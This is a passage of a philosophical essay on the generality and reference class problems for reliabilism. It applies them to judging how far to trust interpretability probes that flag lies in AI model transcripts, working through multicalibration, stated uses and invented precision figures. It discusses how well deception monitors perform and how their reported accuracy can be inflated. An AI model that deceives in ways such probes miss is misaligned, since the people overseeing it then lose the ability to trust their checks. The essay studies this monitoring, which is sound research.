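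One could also allow only factors that correspond to natural kinds, meaning kinds that figure in scientific laws. This would probably exclude "near maples". But different sciences divide the same events differently, and Dutant and Olsson see no good way to choose between them. If we combine the divisions of psychology and neuroscience, the resulting classes may not figure in any law. If we use only physics, it is hard to see how the classes would relate to truth. The problem is worse for probes, since nobody has a settled list of the natural kinds of transcripts or activations.

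Dutant and Olsson's worry that there may be no single broadest type seems less serious. Suppose a probe is wrong only about transcripts that are both long and stylised. Then its flags on short transcripts form a homogeneous class, and so do its flags on plain ones. The two classes overlap on short, plain transcripts, but neither contains the other. If we may join types with "or", then "short or plain" is a broader homogeneous type that contains both. Even if we may not, the two classes must be equally reliable, because a homogeneous class has the same reliability as each of its parts, and the overlap is part of both. However, this reply needs the overlap to count as a type, which a restriction to natural kinds might prevent.

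### Kampa's repair

Kampa accepts the proof but thinks Beebe's rule needs only one more condition. In the philosophy journal *Episteme*, he proposes that a narrower type is admissible only if its problem, algorithm and kind of mind are together more specific than those of the broader type. Suppose a type has five episodes, three of which led to true beliefs and two to false ones. If all five addressed the same problem in the same way, we can't put the three successes in a narrower type of their own, so the reliability stays at 60%. For the same reason, we can't narrow a type by date or time alone.

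Seeing a duck clearly rather than through fog doesn't seem to change the problem, the algorithm or the mind, so Kampa's condition might put both in the same type. He replies that an information-processing problem is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and that a clear view provides different inputs. Since clear views are only some of the possible views, forming beliefs from them is a more specific problem and can have its own type.

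This gives good results for some probes. A pirate's style changes the activations a probe receives, so we can count pirate-style answers separately if the probe does worse on them. The day of the week normally doesn't affect those activations, so we can't count Tuesdays separately, even if the probe's flags happened to be right more often then.

But Kampa's reply seems to bring the collapse back. If a smaller set of inputs makes a problem more specific, then "multiplying 2 by 2" is more specific than "multiplying two numbers". It is also homogeneous and perfectly reliable, so the woman who adds is again perfectly justified. In arithmetic the input settles whether an answer is right, so the problems a method gets right form a set of inputs, and Kampa's condition doesn't stop us from separating them from the rest. He suggests that inputs need not be divided more finely than the concepts people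 apply to what they perceive. This would exclude some very narrow types, but not "multiplying 2 by 2", because anyone who multiplies has the concept of 2.

Both versions of the rule also require us to say definitely what problem a process solves. Dutant and Olsson point out that Smith might be identifying the species of this tree or finding out whether there are maples nearby. The same question arises for Kumar's deception probe, which was much better at detecting instructions to deceive than at detecting false answers.

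### The reference class problem in probability

Salmon illustrates the reference class problem with William Smith, a 40-year-old American man and heavy smoker who wants to predict whether he will be alive in 15 years. The survival rate for 40-year-old American men differs from the rate for heavy smokers. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, starts from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's answer, which is to use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics.

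According to Buchholz, Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem affects all the common interpretations of probability. Hájek also objects to Reichenbach's answer because we can't always say which of two classes is narrower. Men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men, but neither is narrower than the other.

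A court in New York faced this problem after officials caught Charles Shonubi at John F. Kennedy Airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled. The court first multiplied the amount from his last trip by eight, which gives about 3.4 kilograms, but the judgment was overturned because it lacked "specific evidence". The next estimate used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between his first and last trips. Critics asked why the class was not all smugglers at that airport, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, so he belonged to that class too.

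The reference class problem and the generality problem are closely related, but they differ in what we are trying to find out. The judge in Shonubi's case wanted the best estimate of an amount, so any information that improved it was useful. A reliabilist wants to know how good a method is, and using information that improves a prediction can mean crediting a bad method for luck, as the case of Smith among the maples shows.

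Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can overcome the reference class problem in some situations. In classical statistics, a model that uses many features of each case corresponds to a narrow reference class. With few cases, such a model tends to fit accidents of the data and predict new cases badly. Some deep networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well, even when each case has very many features. Buchholz compares this to drawing an accurate conclusion from a very narrow class.

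Roth and Tolbert (2025), however, argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that training alone does not avoid the problem, because it amounts to finding groups of similar cases automatically. They seem to be right about interpretability tools. The accuracy Buchholz has in mind is an average over new cases from the same population as the training data, and someone still has to ask whether that population is the right class for a particular output.

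### What narrow types cost in data

Whichever type is relevant, someone who wants to know its reliability has to estimate it from a limited number of cases. Suppose a probe raises *n* flags and all of them turn out to be correct. If its true error rate is *e* and the flags are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

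*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If the probe made no errors in 300 flags, its error rate could still be as high as 1.0%. If the engineer divides the flags evenly among ten topics, she has 30 per topic, and the error rate for each topic could be as high as 9.5%. If she also divides them by length and style, she has 40 classes with seven or eight flags each, and the error rate in a class with eight flags could be as high as 31%. She can therefore say much less about the probe's reliability in each class than about its reliability overall.

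Finding out whether a factor splits a type takes even more data. If a probe's flags are right 95% of the time on one topic and 90% on another, the engineer needs about 430 flags on each topic to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Beebe's rule requires that a factor make no difference at all, and no finite test can show that.

In practice the engineer will reasonably stop dividing when her data run out. But it would be odd if the relevant type itself depended on how much data she has. If it did, labelling another thousand flags would narrow the type, and could make a belief formed last week unjustified even though the probe had not changed. A reliabilist can avoid this by saying that the amount of data limits only what we know about a belief's justification.

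### Reliability under several types at once

All of these proposals try to find one relevant type, but a few philosophers have dropped that aim. Dutant and Olsson mention Mark Wunderlich's proposal to give each belief a list of numbers, one for the reliability of each type that the process that produced the belief falls under. The list is complete, but the proposal still needs a rule for turning it into a verdict.

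A more definite version builds on Comesaña's pairs of belief and evidence. It requires the process to be reliable both for the exact pair and for a series of broader pairs around it. This is a condition on knowledge, though one could impose a similar condition on justification. Suppose someone recognises one shade of red perfectly but gets every other shade wrong. When she sees that shade and names it, her process is perfectly reliable for the exact pair. But it is very unreliable for a slightly broader pair that covers judgments about shades in general, so she doesn't know what shade she is looking at. The condition also rules out knowledge for the woman who adds, since her method fails once we include any other multiplication problem.

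A weakness matters more when the person often encounters the things he misjudges. Someone who is bad only at shades of violet can still know that an object is orange if violet things are rare. If 80% of the objects around him are violet, most of his judgments about shades are wrong, and he may not know that the object is orange. In the earlier invented example, the probe's flags on short exchanges were correct 90% of the time, but its overall precision was 84% or 60%, depending on how many flags fell on coding sessions. With a threshold of 80%, a flag on a short exchange would always pass if judged by the probe's precision on short exchanges, but if judged by overall precision, it would pass only when few flags fell on coding sessions.

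This seems too harsh on a reader who knows that the transcript is a short exchange. Her evidence already distinguishes it from the coding sessions, so the number of those sessions shouldn't affect her justification. The condition also needs to limit how broad the pairs can be, because every flag falls under some type as broad as "believing the output of a machine", which may well be unreliable. Setting that limit again requires a choice about which pairs are similar enough, but the choice may matter less than before. If a flag has a good record under every plausible description, people who disagree about the relevant type can still agree that the belief is justified.

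### Scores that hold in every group

Computer scientists have a method for getting good records under many descriptions at once. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018, in research on the fairness of algorithms, under the name multicalibration. Suppose a model gives each case *e* a score *f*(*e*) between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the case is positive, for example that a transcript contains a lie. Roth and Tolbert call the model consistent with a group *S* if, up to a small error ε,

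average score in *S* ≈ share of positive cases in *S*.

The model is multicalibrated if it is consistent with every group on a list. The groups may overlap, and they may depend on the model's own scores, as in "short exchanges with a score of 0.8". If the list includes such a group for each kind of transcript at each score, then within each kind, about a fraction *v* of the transcripts with a score of *v* are positive.

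An invented example shows how this differs from ordinary calibration. A probe gives half of 400 transcripts a score of 0.8 and the other half a score of 0.4:

| Score | Lies in short exchanges | Lies in coding sessions | Lies in both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| 0.4 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |

Across both groups combined, the scores match the actual frequency of lies exactly. But a score of 0.8 is too low for short exchanges and too high for coding sessions, so the probe is not multicalibrated with respect to these two groups. The engineer can fix this by changing the scores to 0.95 and 0.50 for short exchanges and to 0.65 and 0.30 for coding sessions. The average squared difference between a score and the outcome (1 for a lie and 0 otherwise) then falls from 0.200 to 0.184. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that such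 a correction always reduces this error. Since the error can't fall below zero, an engineer who keeps correcting the scores will eventually make them calibrated for every group on her list.

Before the correction, if a reader believed that the model lied in every transcript with a score of at least 0.8, she was right 80% of the time overall, 95% on short exchanges and 65% on coding sessions. Which of these figures counted as her reliability depended on the process type. After the correction, she forms the belief only about the 100 short exchanges with a score of 0.95. More generally, if she uses a multicalibrated score with a threshold of 0.9, at least about 90% of her beliefs will be true in every listed group that contains enough such cases. She doesn't have to decide which listed group is the relevant type, because the belief is reliable under all of them. It also stays reliable if there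 are more coding sessions next month, as long as the short exchanges and the coding sessions each stay the same. However, some transcripts no longer get a flag, including the 65 coding sessions with lies that had a score of 0.8.

The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but quickly as the groups become rarer. It is therefore feasible to use a long list of common groups, but including even one very rare group can require a lot of data.

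### When two models disagree

Two multicalibrated models can still give different scores to the same case. We can see this with the 400 flags on geography and medicine. Suppose one engineer builds a model that looks only at the topic, and another builds one that looks only at the style:

| Flags (100 of each) | Score by topic | Score by style | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, geography | 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% |
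| Stylised, geography | 0.8 | 0.4 | 70% |
| Plain, medicine | 0.4 | 0.8 | 70% |
| Stylised, medicine | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated over all 400 flags, but one scores a flag on a stylised answer about geography at 0.8 and the other scores it at 0.4. Roth and Tolbert call this the reference class problem at scale, which arises when two models fit every group anyone has checked but still often disagree widely.

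Their solution is to form new groups from the cases where the models disagree. One group contains the cases where the topic model gives the higher score, which here are the stylised answers about geography. The share of these flags that are correct can't be close to both 0.8 and 0.4, so at least one model must be wrong about the group. The share turns out to be 70%, so both engineers change their scores for the group to 0.7. They do the same for plain answers about medicine, where the style model gives the higher score. Each correction makes the models more accurate, and the process stops when the models rarely disagree.

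The models in the table now agree on every case, but they still share an error. Both give stylised answers about medicine a score of 0.4, even though only 10% of those flags are correct. This happens because the method covers only cases where the models disagree. Checking calibration again would reveal the error, since these answers are now the only cases with a score of 0.4. Roth and Tolbert also describe a stricter procedure, cross-calibration, which checks each model against groups defined by both models' scores.

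They give a rough idea of the data required. If both models start with an average squared error of at most 0.1, getting them to agree to within 0.05 on 95% of cases takes on the order of 34,000 labelled cases. This number doesn't increase with the number of features that describe each case. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on more transcripts than that, but this procedure needs a random sample from the population in which people will use the scores. For deception in everyday use, somebody would have to find out whether the model lied in tens of thousands of ordinary transcripts.

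### Who lists the groups, and what follows for one case

Multicalibration doesn't guarantee calibration for groups that nobody listed. If an engineer lists topic and length but not style, her scores could be calibrated for every topic and length but badly wrong for answers written in a pirate style. Disagreement between models can reveal a missing group, but not if both models leave out the same feature. For example, two probes trained only on plain answers might fail on the same stylised ones.

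Roth and Tolbert describe how the historian John Hope Franklin was walking through his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so she may have inferred that he was an attendant from accurate statistics about Black people in the club. But Franklin was not wearing the uniform that all the attendants wore. She could not have learned from statistics about race alone that she was leaving out the feature that mattered.

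Listing every possible group would not solve the problem either. The list would include groups such as "flags that turned out to be correct", and the only scores consistent with all of them would be 1 for every lie and 0 for everything else. This is Dutant and Olsson's collapse again. Multicalibration avoids it by using a limited list of groups that are common enough to measure. That limit is sensible for prediction, but a reliabilist would have to explain why the groups an engineer can practically measure are the ones that determine justification.

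Roth and Tolbert accept that their method does not solve the problem for a single case. They discuss a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he failed to pay seems to be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether we count all spectators, the Scouts or the Canadians. With these exact numbers, we can work out that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian. If twelve people had paid, we could not tell whether Alfred was one of them.

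A flag can be as unusual as Alfred. Suppose a probe is multicalibrated for answers in Welsh and for answers about medicine, with 300 cases in each group, and it flags the only answer that belongs to both groups. Changing that answer's score from 0.1 to 0.9 moves each group's average by less than 0.3 percentage points, which is too little for any realistic test to detect. The probe could therefore give this answer almost any score and remain consistent with both groups.

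## Typing by purpose, and whether other theories of justification escape the problem

Someone assessing an unusual flag usually has a reason for doing so. She may need to decide whether to spend an hour reading the transcript, or whether the company should withdraw the model. Some philosophers think the situation of the person assessing a belief determines which process type is relevant, so no rule has to pick one type for everybody.

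### Letting the conversation decide

Mark Heller proposed a view of this kind in 1995. In everyday life, people can tell a reliable car from an unreliable one without a rule for choosing how to describe each start. The same start could be described as happening in the morning, in normal conditions, or after somebody turned a key. Heller therefore considers it unreasonable to demand a general principle for choosing process types. In his view, what the phrase "the process that led to her belief" refers to depends on context, much as "the cat" refers to different cats in different conversations. The relevant context is that of the person assessing the belief, who may not be the person who holds it.

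Conee and Feldman agree that "reliable" is sensitive to context. But context often settles only *how* reliable a process has to be, without identifying the relevant process type. They accept that a conversation sometimes identifies the type too. In their example, Jones says that he has three ways to start his old car: rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. If he then jump-starts it and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which type he means because he has just listed the options.

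Most conversations contain no such list. When Jones remarks that Smith knows there is a maple nearby, he may be thinking of seeing familiar objects, of seeing well-lit trees, or of no process at all, and his remark seems true in each case. Speakers can also be wrong about the process. In another of Conee and Feldman's examples, Jones watches Smith glimpse a bird in poor light and says that she can't know its species. But Smith recognised the bird by its song, a possibility Jones hadn't considered, so her process doesn't belong to the type he has in mind.

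In a meeting about a probe's flag, one person could easily be thinking of the probe's whole record while another is thinking of its record on coding sessions. Everyone could also easily assume that the usual probe raised the flag, even though an engineer had replaced it the week before.

*Reliabilism and Relativism* (2015) tries to repair Heller's view by making the type of process depend on what people need instead of what they have in mind. On this view, the relevant type is the one that best explains the belief, given the evaluator's purpose. Suppose an impatient driver crashes at a roundabout where heavy traffic has caused many accidents. For a jury deciding who was responsible, the best explanation is the driver's recklessness, while for someone trying to improve the city's transport, it is the traffic. The jury's best explanation stays the same even if the jurors don't know how the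 man was driving, so a mistake about the process no longer changes the type.

The paper accepts that a belief can then be justified relative to one purpose and not another, and denies that any function leads from the features of a context to the best explanation. It is therefore hard to see how the view meets Conee and Feldman's demand for a principled choice, since an evaluator could match a purpose with whatever type gives the desired verdict. The paper's main example doesn't help much. Ravonda sees a postal worker through a window, and the evaluators' purpose is to evaluate her belief. Every evaluator of every belief has that purpose, so it can't favour "seeing a postal worker in normal conditions" over "seeing". More specific purposes, such as deciding which transcripts to read, look more promising.

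### The names people give to processes

Ordinary talk may narrow the choice of process type more than Conee and Feldman allow. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, treats part of the dispute as a question for experiment. Two groups would watch the same short films of someone forming a belief. One group would say whether the belief is justified, and the other whether the person formed it reliably. As Olsson reads them, Conee and Feldman predict that the first group will mostly agree and that the second will give scattered answers, because its members have no guidance on which type of process to consider. Olsson expected people within each group to agree and the two groups' answers to match.

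His reason comes from psychology. People shown a kitchen chair tend to call it a chair, rather than furniture or a kitchen chair. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues called this middle level basic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in one of their studies at least 530 of 540 answers used the same middle-level word for an object. The usual explanation is that the middle level is a compromise between economy and usefulness. "Furniture" gives almost no information about a thing, while "kitchen chair" adds little to "chair". In *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, Olsson (2016) suggests that "seeing" is basic in the same way, between "perceiving" and "seeing clearly".

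Martin Jönsson ran experiments along these lines in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013). In two studies, people freely named the processes, and the results supported a basic level. In a third, judgments of reliability correlated very strongly with judgments of justification and knowledge. Olsson reports that everyone agreed on the process for some of the films. This is good evidence against the prediction of scattered answers, but the basic-level explanation is less secure. In *Linguistic Convergence in Verbs for Belief-forming Processes*, Jönsson found that people converge on verbs, but that the verbs don't form a neat hierarchy like the one for furniture. He concludes that his results only partly support Olsson's proposal.

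Goldman raised a different difficulty in letters to Olsson. Seeing is reliable, seeing something partly hidden is not, and seeing a person whose face is visible but whose coat is hidden is reliable again. Under Olsson's revised rule, we first determine whether the narrowest category that people have put forward is reliable. The relevant type is then the broadest category for which the answer is the same. This makes the type "seeing" if only the coat is hidden, and "seeing something partly hidden" if the face is hidden.

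The rule gives odd results when someone proposes a new category. In the earlier invented example, a probe's flags were correct 90% of the time on short exchanges and 60% of the time overall. Suppose a process must be right 80% of the time to count as reliable, and the flag is on a short exchange about medicine. If nobody has mentioned medicine, the narrowest category is "short exchanges", which is reliable, so the belief is justified. Then an engineer points out that only 14 of the 20 flags on short medical exchanges were correct. The narrowest category is now unreliable, so the rule selects the broadest category that is also unreliable, "flags from this probe". By mentioning a narrower category, the engineer has changed the relevant type to a broader one and made the belief unjustified.

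Olsson expects people to stop proposing categories fairly soon, which is plausible for a conversation about whether somebody saw Susan. But software can divide a probe's test results into thousands of categories in seconds.

Interpretability tools also lack everyday names. Jönsson's films showed everyday situations, and nobody seems to have asked people how they would describe a researcher reading the label of an SAE feature. They might say that she "looked it up" or that "the computer told her", but either description would be far too broad. Specialists could develop a basic level of their own. Tanaka and Taylor found in 1991 that experts on dogs or birds used narrower names in their own field about as often as the usual ones. But interpretability researchers have so far converged on words like "probe", "SAE" and "self-report", which omit most of what affects reliability, such as the instruction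 pair that explained most of the variance in Natarajan and colleagues' probes.

Even perfect agreement would not establish how reliable a process is, because the experiments measure how reliable people think it is. Their judgments may be a good guide for eyesight, since everyone has a lifetime's experience of it, but few people have any experience of how often a probe is right. Olsson himself says that his account describes how people classify processes and gives no method for finding the type they ought to use.

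### Stating the use in advance

A written claim can specify details that people leave out in ordinary conversation. Suppose a company's safety report contains this sentence: "When this probe scores above 0.9 on a short factual exchange with the March version of model M, the model has lied in at least 85% of cases." The sentence specifies the model, the inputs, the property and the tolerated error, none of which depends on what anyone is thinking.

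This answers both of Conee and Feldman's replies to Heller, at least for flags that the sentence covers. It singles out one type, as Jones did when he listed his ways of starting the car. If a flag comes from the April version, the claim does not apply to it, even if everyone in the meeting believes it does. The tolerated error also fixes how reliable the process has to be, which reliabilists usually leave vague.

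Interpretability researchers have their own reasons for wanting such statements. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that a study should specify its estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question. If the question is about cause and effect, the study should also specify an intervention class, meaning the kinds of change to the model that it has in mind. Their example is refusal. To show that the activations *h* affect whether a model refuses a request, and don't merely predict it, a researcher has to replace them with other values *h*′ and measure

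effect = P(refuse | *h* replaced by *h*′) − P(refuse).

Even this doesn't show that she has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect extends to new ways of tricking the model. A claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt needs stronger evidence still. Joshi and colleagues give several examples of claims that go further than the usual evidence for them:

| Method | Claim that researchers would like to make | What the evidence supports |
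|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The features are a unique set of concepts | These features rebuild the training activations well from few items |
| Automatic labels for features | The feature stands for the concept in its label | The label predicts when the feature is active on new text |
| Circuit discovery | This circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Disabling the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |

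The paper is about evidence, not process types, but its advice supplies part of what a reliabilist needs. An estimand specifies which belief the process is supposed to produce, and therefore what counts as getting it right. A stated equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, shows when a belief is more specific than the evidence supports. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a study can't support a belief about sentiment alone. Jayabahu's conversations with allies had the same problem, because the secret bit always matched the prescribed answer.

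An estimand still needs a population of prompts. Suppose replacing the activations raises refusals from 60% to 95% on direct requests for help with a crime, but only from 20% to 25% on the same requests framed as role play. The effect is 35 percentage points on the direct requests, 5 on the role play, and 20 on an equal mixture. All three are correct values of the formula, so a researcher who gives the formula without naming the prompts has not fully specified her claim.

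Validity theory, which psychologists developed for educational and psychological tests, leads to similar advice. It treats validity as a property of an interpretation of test scores for a particular use, rather than of the test itself. Some researchers now apply it to AI benchmarks. A high score on medical exam questions may support the conclusion that a model would pass the exam, but not that it can safely advise patients. Similarly, a flag from the invented probe that was right about only 16.8% of its flags in everyday use is a poor reason to believe that a given transcript contains a lie. The probe is still quite useful for deciding which transcripts to read, because someone who reads the 357 it flagged out of 10,000 will find 60 of the 100 lies.

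Typing by stated use has limits as a theory of justification. Many people form beliefs from tools that have no stated use, and those beliefs can surely still be justified or unjustified. Statements can also overlap. If one team correctly claims 85% for short exchanges and another correctly claims 60% for questions about medicine, a flag on a short exchange about medicine falls under both claims. The teams could write a further claim for the overlap, but that claim would overlap with others. On the relativist view this is acceptable, because the belief is justified relative to one use and not the other, but that leaves open whether the belief is justified independently of any stated use.

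### Choosing a flattering use

People who state the use may also choose one that makes their tool look good. An engineer who has seen the results can do this without lying. Suppose a probe's true precision is 70% on each of 20 topics, and she has 20 flags per topic. The chance that at least 18 of the 20 flags on a given topic are correct is about 3.5%, but if the topics are independent, the chance that this happens on at least one topic is about 51%. If it happens on astronomy, she can announce that the probe is for questions about astronomy, where at least 90% of its flags were correct.

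The standard remedy is to specify the use before anyone sees the results, which works against this sort of luck. If she has to name the topic beforehand, her chance of getting such a misleading figure drops from 51% to 3.5%. She would also avoid most of the inflation that comes from picking the best of many specialised probes afterwards.

But *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* (Bishop, 2009) gives a case that shows choosing the type early is not enough. Paula balances her chequebook from noon to 4:55, doing a few thousand simple sums, then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends the optimistic beliefs in advance by pointing out that they will belong to a highly reliable type, the beliefs she forms between noon and five. If she gets 2,997 of 3,000 sums right and all ten of her optimistic beliefs are false, 99.6% of the beliefs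 of that type are still true.

Paula did not wait for any results, and she is right about the rate. An engineer could do much the same by promising in January that at least 85% of the probe's flags this year will be correct, knowing that nearly all of them will be on easy transcripts. If 95% of the flags are on short exchanges and 5% are on coding sessions, with precisions of 90% and 30% as before, then 87% of all flags are correct. She keeps her promise even though it also covers the coding sessions, where most flags are wrong.

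We could add that a claim must hold separately for each kind of case that the reader can tell apart. Paula can tell a sum from a hope, and the engineer's readers can tell a short exchange from a coding session, so both claims would fail. This seems to me the right sort of repair, but it makes the type depend mostly on which cases the reader can tell apart, rather than on the stated use. It also needs a limit, because a reader can tell almost any two transcripts apart, and the single-case problem returns if the claim must hold for each transcript separately.

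We have another reason to doubt that timing matters to justification itself. Suppose two engineers build identical probes and make the same claim about the same inputs, one before testing and the other after. The probes' flags are correct equally often, so the probes are equally reliable. We have better grounds for believing the first engineer's figure only because she could not have chosen her claim to fit the results. Fixing the use in advance makes our estimate of reliability more trustworthy, but it doesn't explain why the type that somebody fixed is the relevant one.

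### A list of indicators instead of a type

Durán's computational reliabilism puts less weight on any single number. On his account, an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, and an algorithm is reliable if people specified, coded, used and maintained it with the help of "reliability indicators". These come from sources such as formal methods, performance metrics, expert competence and the practices of research communities. For a probe, they might include its held-out test score, a successful replication by another laboratory, a check after each model update, and the experience of the people who run it.

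This resembles an earlier proposal by the reliabilist Frederick Schmitt, who in 1992 listed five constraints on relevant types. Among other things, such types should be salient and belong to everyday psychology, and their instances should resemble each other intrinsically. He thought reliabilists did not also need a strict criterion, because we have intuitions about which processes are relevant.

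Conee and Feldman reply that nobody has intuitions about "the relevant type", a technical term that reliabilists invented. People do have intuitions about what affects justification, such as how attentive someone was, but reliabilism is supposed to explain those. They also object that Schmitt's constraints conflict and that he weighs them differently from case to case. With enough freedom to set the weights, they say, one could get acceptable verdicts even from factors such as how long the process took, how much energy it used and how far its cause was from the centre of the earth.

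Durán's list is less vulnerable to this objection in one respect. Schmitt's constraints were meant to select a type, and nothing guarantees that a salient type has the right reliability. Durán's indicators are meant to be signs that the algorithm works, and we can check whether they are. Someone could collect a few hundred probes, record which indicators each one had, and measure how well each indicator predicts the share of correct flags. An irrelevant indicator, such as distance from the centre of the earth, would presumably get a weight of zero.

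Without such weights, though, the objection applies. One probe might have an excellent test score but not have been checked since the last model update, while another has a mediocre score that three laboratories have replicated. If we may stress the score in one case and the replications in the other, we can reach whatever verdict we already favoured. Setting the weights from data prevents this, but we then have to choose which probes to collect and on which inputs to count their flags. Weights based on probes used on short exchanges may be wrong for probes used on coding sessions.

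A probe can also satisfy every indicator for one use and fail most of them for another. So "reliable algorithm" doesn't specify what the algorithm is reliable *for*, and we have to settle that before we can count the indicators. I think the list is best understood as advice about gathering evidence of reliability after we have chosen a type. That advice is useful, particularly when we can't trust any single test.

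### Bishop's argument that everyone has the problem

If reliabilists can't choose a type, one might give up reliabilism. The main alternative in this debate is evidentialism, on which a belief is justified if it fits the person's evidence. Conee and Feldman, who are evidentialists, regard the generality problem as a reason to prefer their view.

Bishop argues that switching to another theory of justification doesn't avoid the generality problem. He says every plausible theory has to allow for "reflective justification", in which someone's belief is justified because she knows she reached it by a highly reliable method. His main example is Sandra, a doctor who has to decide whether Sam, a heart attack patient, is likely to die within 30 days without special treatment. She uses a simple set of questions that she knows to be more accurate than doctors' judgment. Patients whose lowest systolic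 blood pressure in the first 24 hours was 91 or less are high risk. The others are high risk only if they are over 62.5 and have sinus tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm.

Sandra gets the answer "low risk" and believes it. She seems justified, apparently because of the method's record. But her reasoning was also an instance of "judging a patient's future from at most three facts", which may be a poor method in general. An evidentialist who says the first method's record supports her belief therefore has to explain why that record counts rather than the record of the more general method.

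Bishop argues that Sandra's decision to use a type does not make it the one that counts, because Paula also decided on a type. If Sandra is simply reasoning by induction, from "most results of this method are true" to "this one is probably true", Paula can offer an induction of the same form.

One could also object that the record doesn't matter because the facts about Sam's age and blood pressure justify the belief on their own. Bishop has a different case for this objection. Someone you know to be an expert on American history tells you that Lincoln was the sixteenth president. If you know almost nothing else about Lincoln, your belief is better justified than ordinary hearsay only because you know that she is usually right. But you were also deferring to whoever was standing closest to you, which is an unreliable way to learn history.

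Finally, an evidentialist might hold as a basic principle that the results of certain methods are justified. Bishop replies that reliabilists could borrow any principle that picks out those methods. Suppose another doctor, Andres, naturally reasons in accordance with Sandra's questions without knowing how his mind does this or how accurate the method is. Whatever makes this method the relevant type for Sandra should make it the relevant type for him too, and a reliabilist can then evaluate his belief by the method's reliability.

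The argument matters for science too, because scientists often defend a result by citing the record of the method that produced it. Newman (2009), in *The No-Miracles Argument, reliabilism, and a methodological version of the generality problem*, uses a version of the problem against philosophers who rely on reliabilism to defend the no-miracles argument against a charge of circularity. The no-miracles argument holds that the success of science shows that its theories are roughly true.

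In *The specificity of the generality problem*, Conee (2013) replies to Bishop that his examples raise no generality problem for some theories, and that an evidentialist can account for the justification in them without facing anything similar. In *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem*, Tolly (2017) defends both Bishop's position and Comesaña's argument that evidentialists must explain what it is for a belief to be based on evidence.

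One natural way to develop the evidentialist answer is to count *all* of a person's evidence. Paula knows that her afternoon's record consists almost entirely of sums and that her last few beliefs are not about sums, so given everything she knows, the record hardly supports them. Sandra has no comparable reason to set her method's record aside. The evidentialist needs no rule that selects one type for either woman, because information about every type can count as evidence, each piece according to its strength.

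This is a good reply to the case of Paula, and I think it shows that evidentialists don't have exactly the reliabilist's problem. A reliabilist has to get one number, or at least one verdict, from many types, whereas evidentialists can weigh the types against each other. But they still need to explain how much weight each piece of information should get.

### Trusting a probe because of its test record

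Someone who believes a flag because the probe did well in tests is in Sandra's position. In an invented example, a researcher knows that 475 of a probe's 500 test flags were correct. The probe then flags a long coding session, and she concludes that the model lied.

The record is 95% correct if she describes it as "flags from this probe". But 470 of the test flags were on short exchanges, and 455 of those were correct (97%). Only 30 were on long transcripts, none of them coding sessions, and 20 of those were correct (67%). For any theory that appeals to the record, Bishop would ask which of these figures bears on her belief.

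Goldman has suggested that this question is less pressing than it looks. In an example reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her shots at a gym. He can't describe her technique in detail, but he can tell that she has one and that it is fairly reliable. Similarly, our researcher might know that the probe does something that usually works. This seems right as long as the next case is like the earlier ones. If Geraldine moves to a windy playground, Henry needs to know whether wind affects her shots, and he can't learn that from her percentage at the gym.

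The evidentialist can say that the researcher should consider all three figures and the absence of coding sessions, and so be much less confident than 95%. How much less is unclear, because the 67% comes from only 30 flags, so chance alone could have moved it by about 17 percentage points either way, and coding sessions may differ from other long transcripts. One careful person might settle on 60% and another on 80%, depending on which similarities between transcripts they think matter. To say who is right, the evidentialist needs what Buijsman's proposal lacked for transcripts, an account of similarity. Conee and Feldman could fairly reply that the evidence may support no precise figure here, since they allow a reliabilist's rule to be vague where the facts about justification are vague. But the reliabilist may then say the same about this case.

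The two theories differ more clearly when the researcher knows less. Suppose the probe's makers published only the total, 475 out of 500, and she has no reason to suspect that the tests omitted coding sessions. Her evidence supports her belief fairly well, so an evidentialist can call the belief justified. A reliabilist who takes "this probe on coding sessions" as the relevant type may have to call it unjustified, however sensibly she reasoned. Publishing less detail can therefore make her belief better justified by evidentialist standards without making the flag any more likely to be correct.
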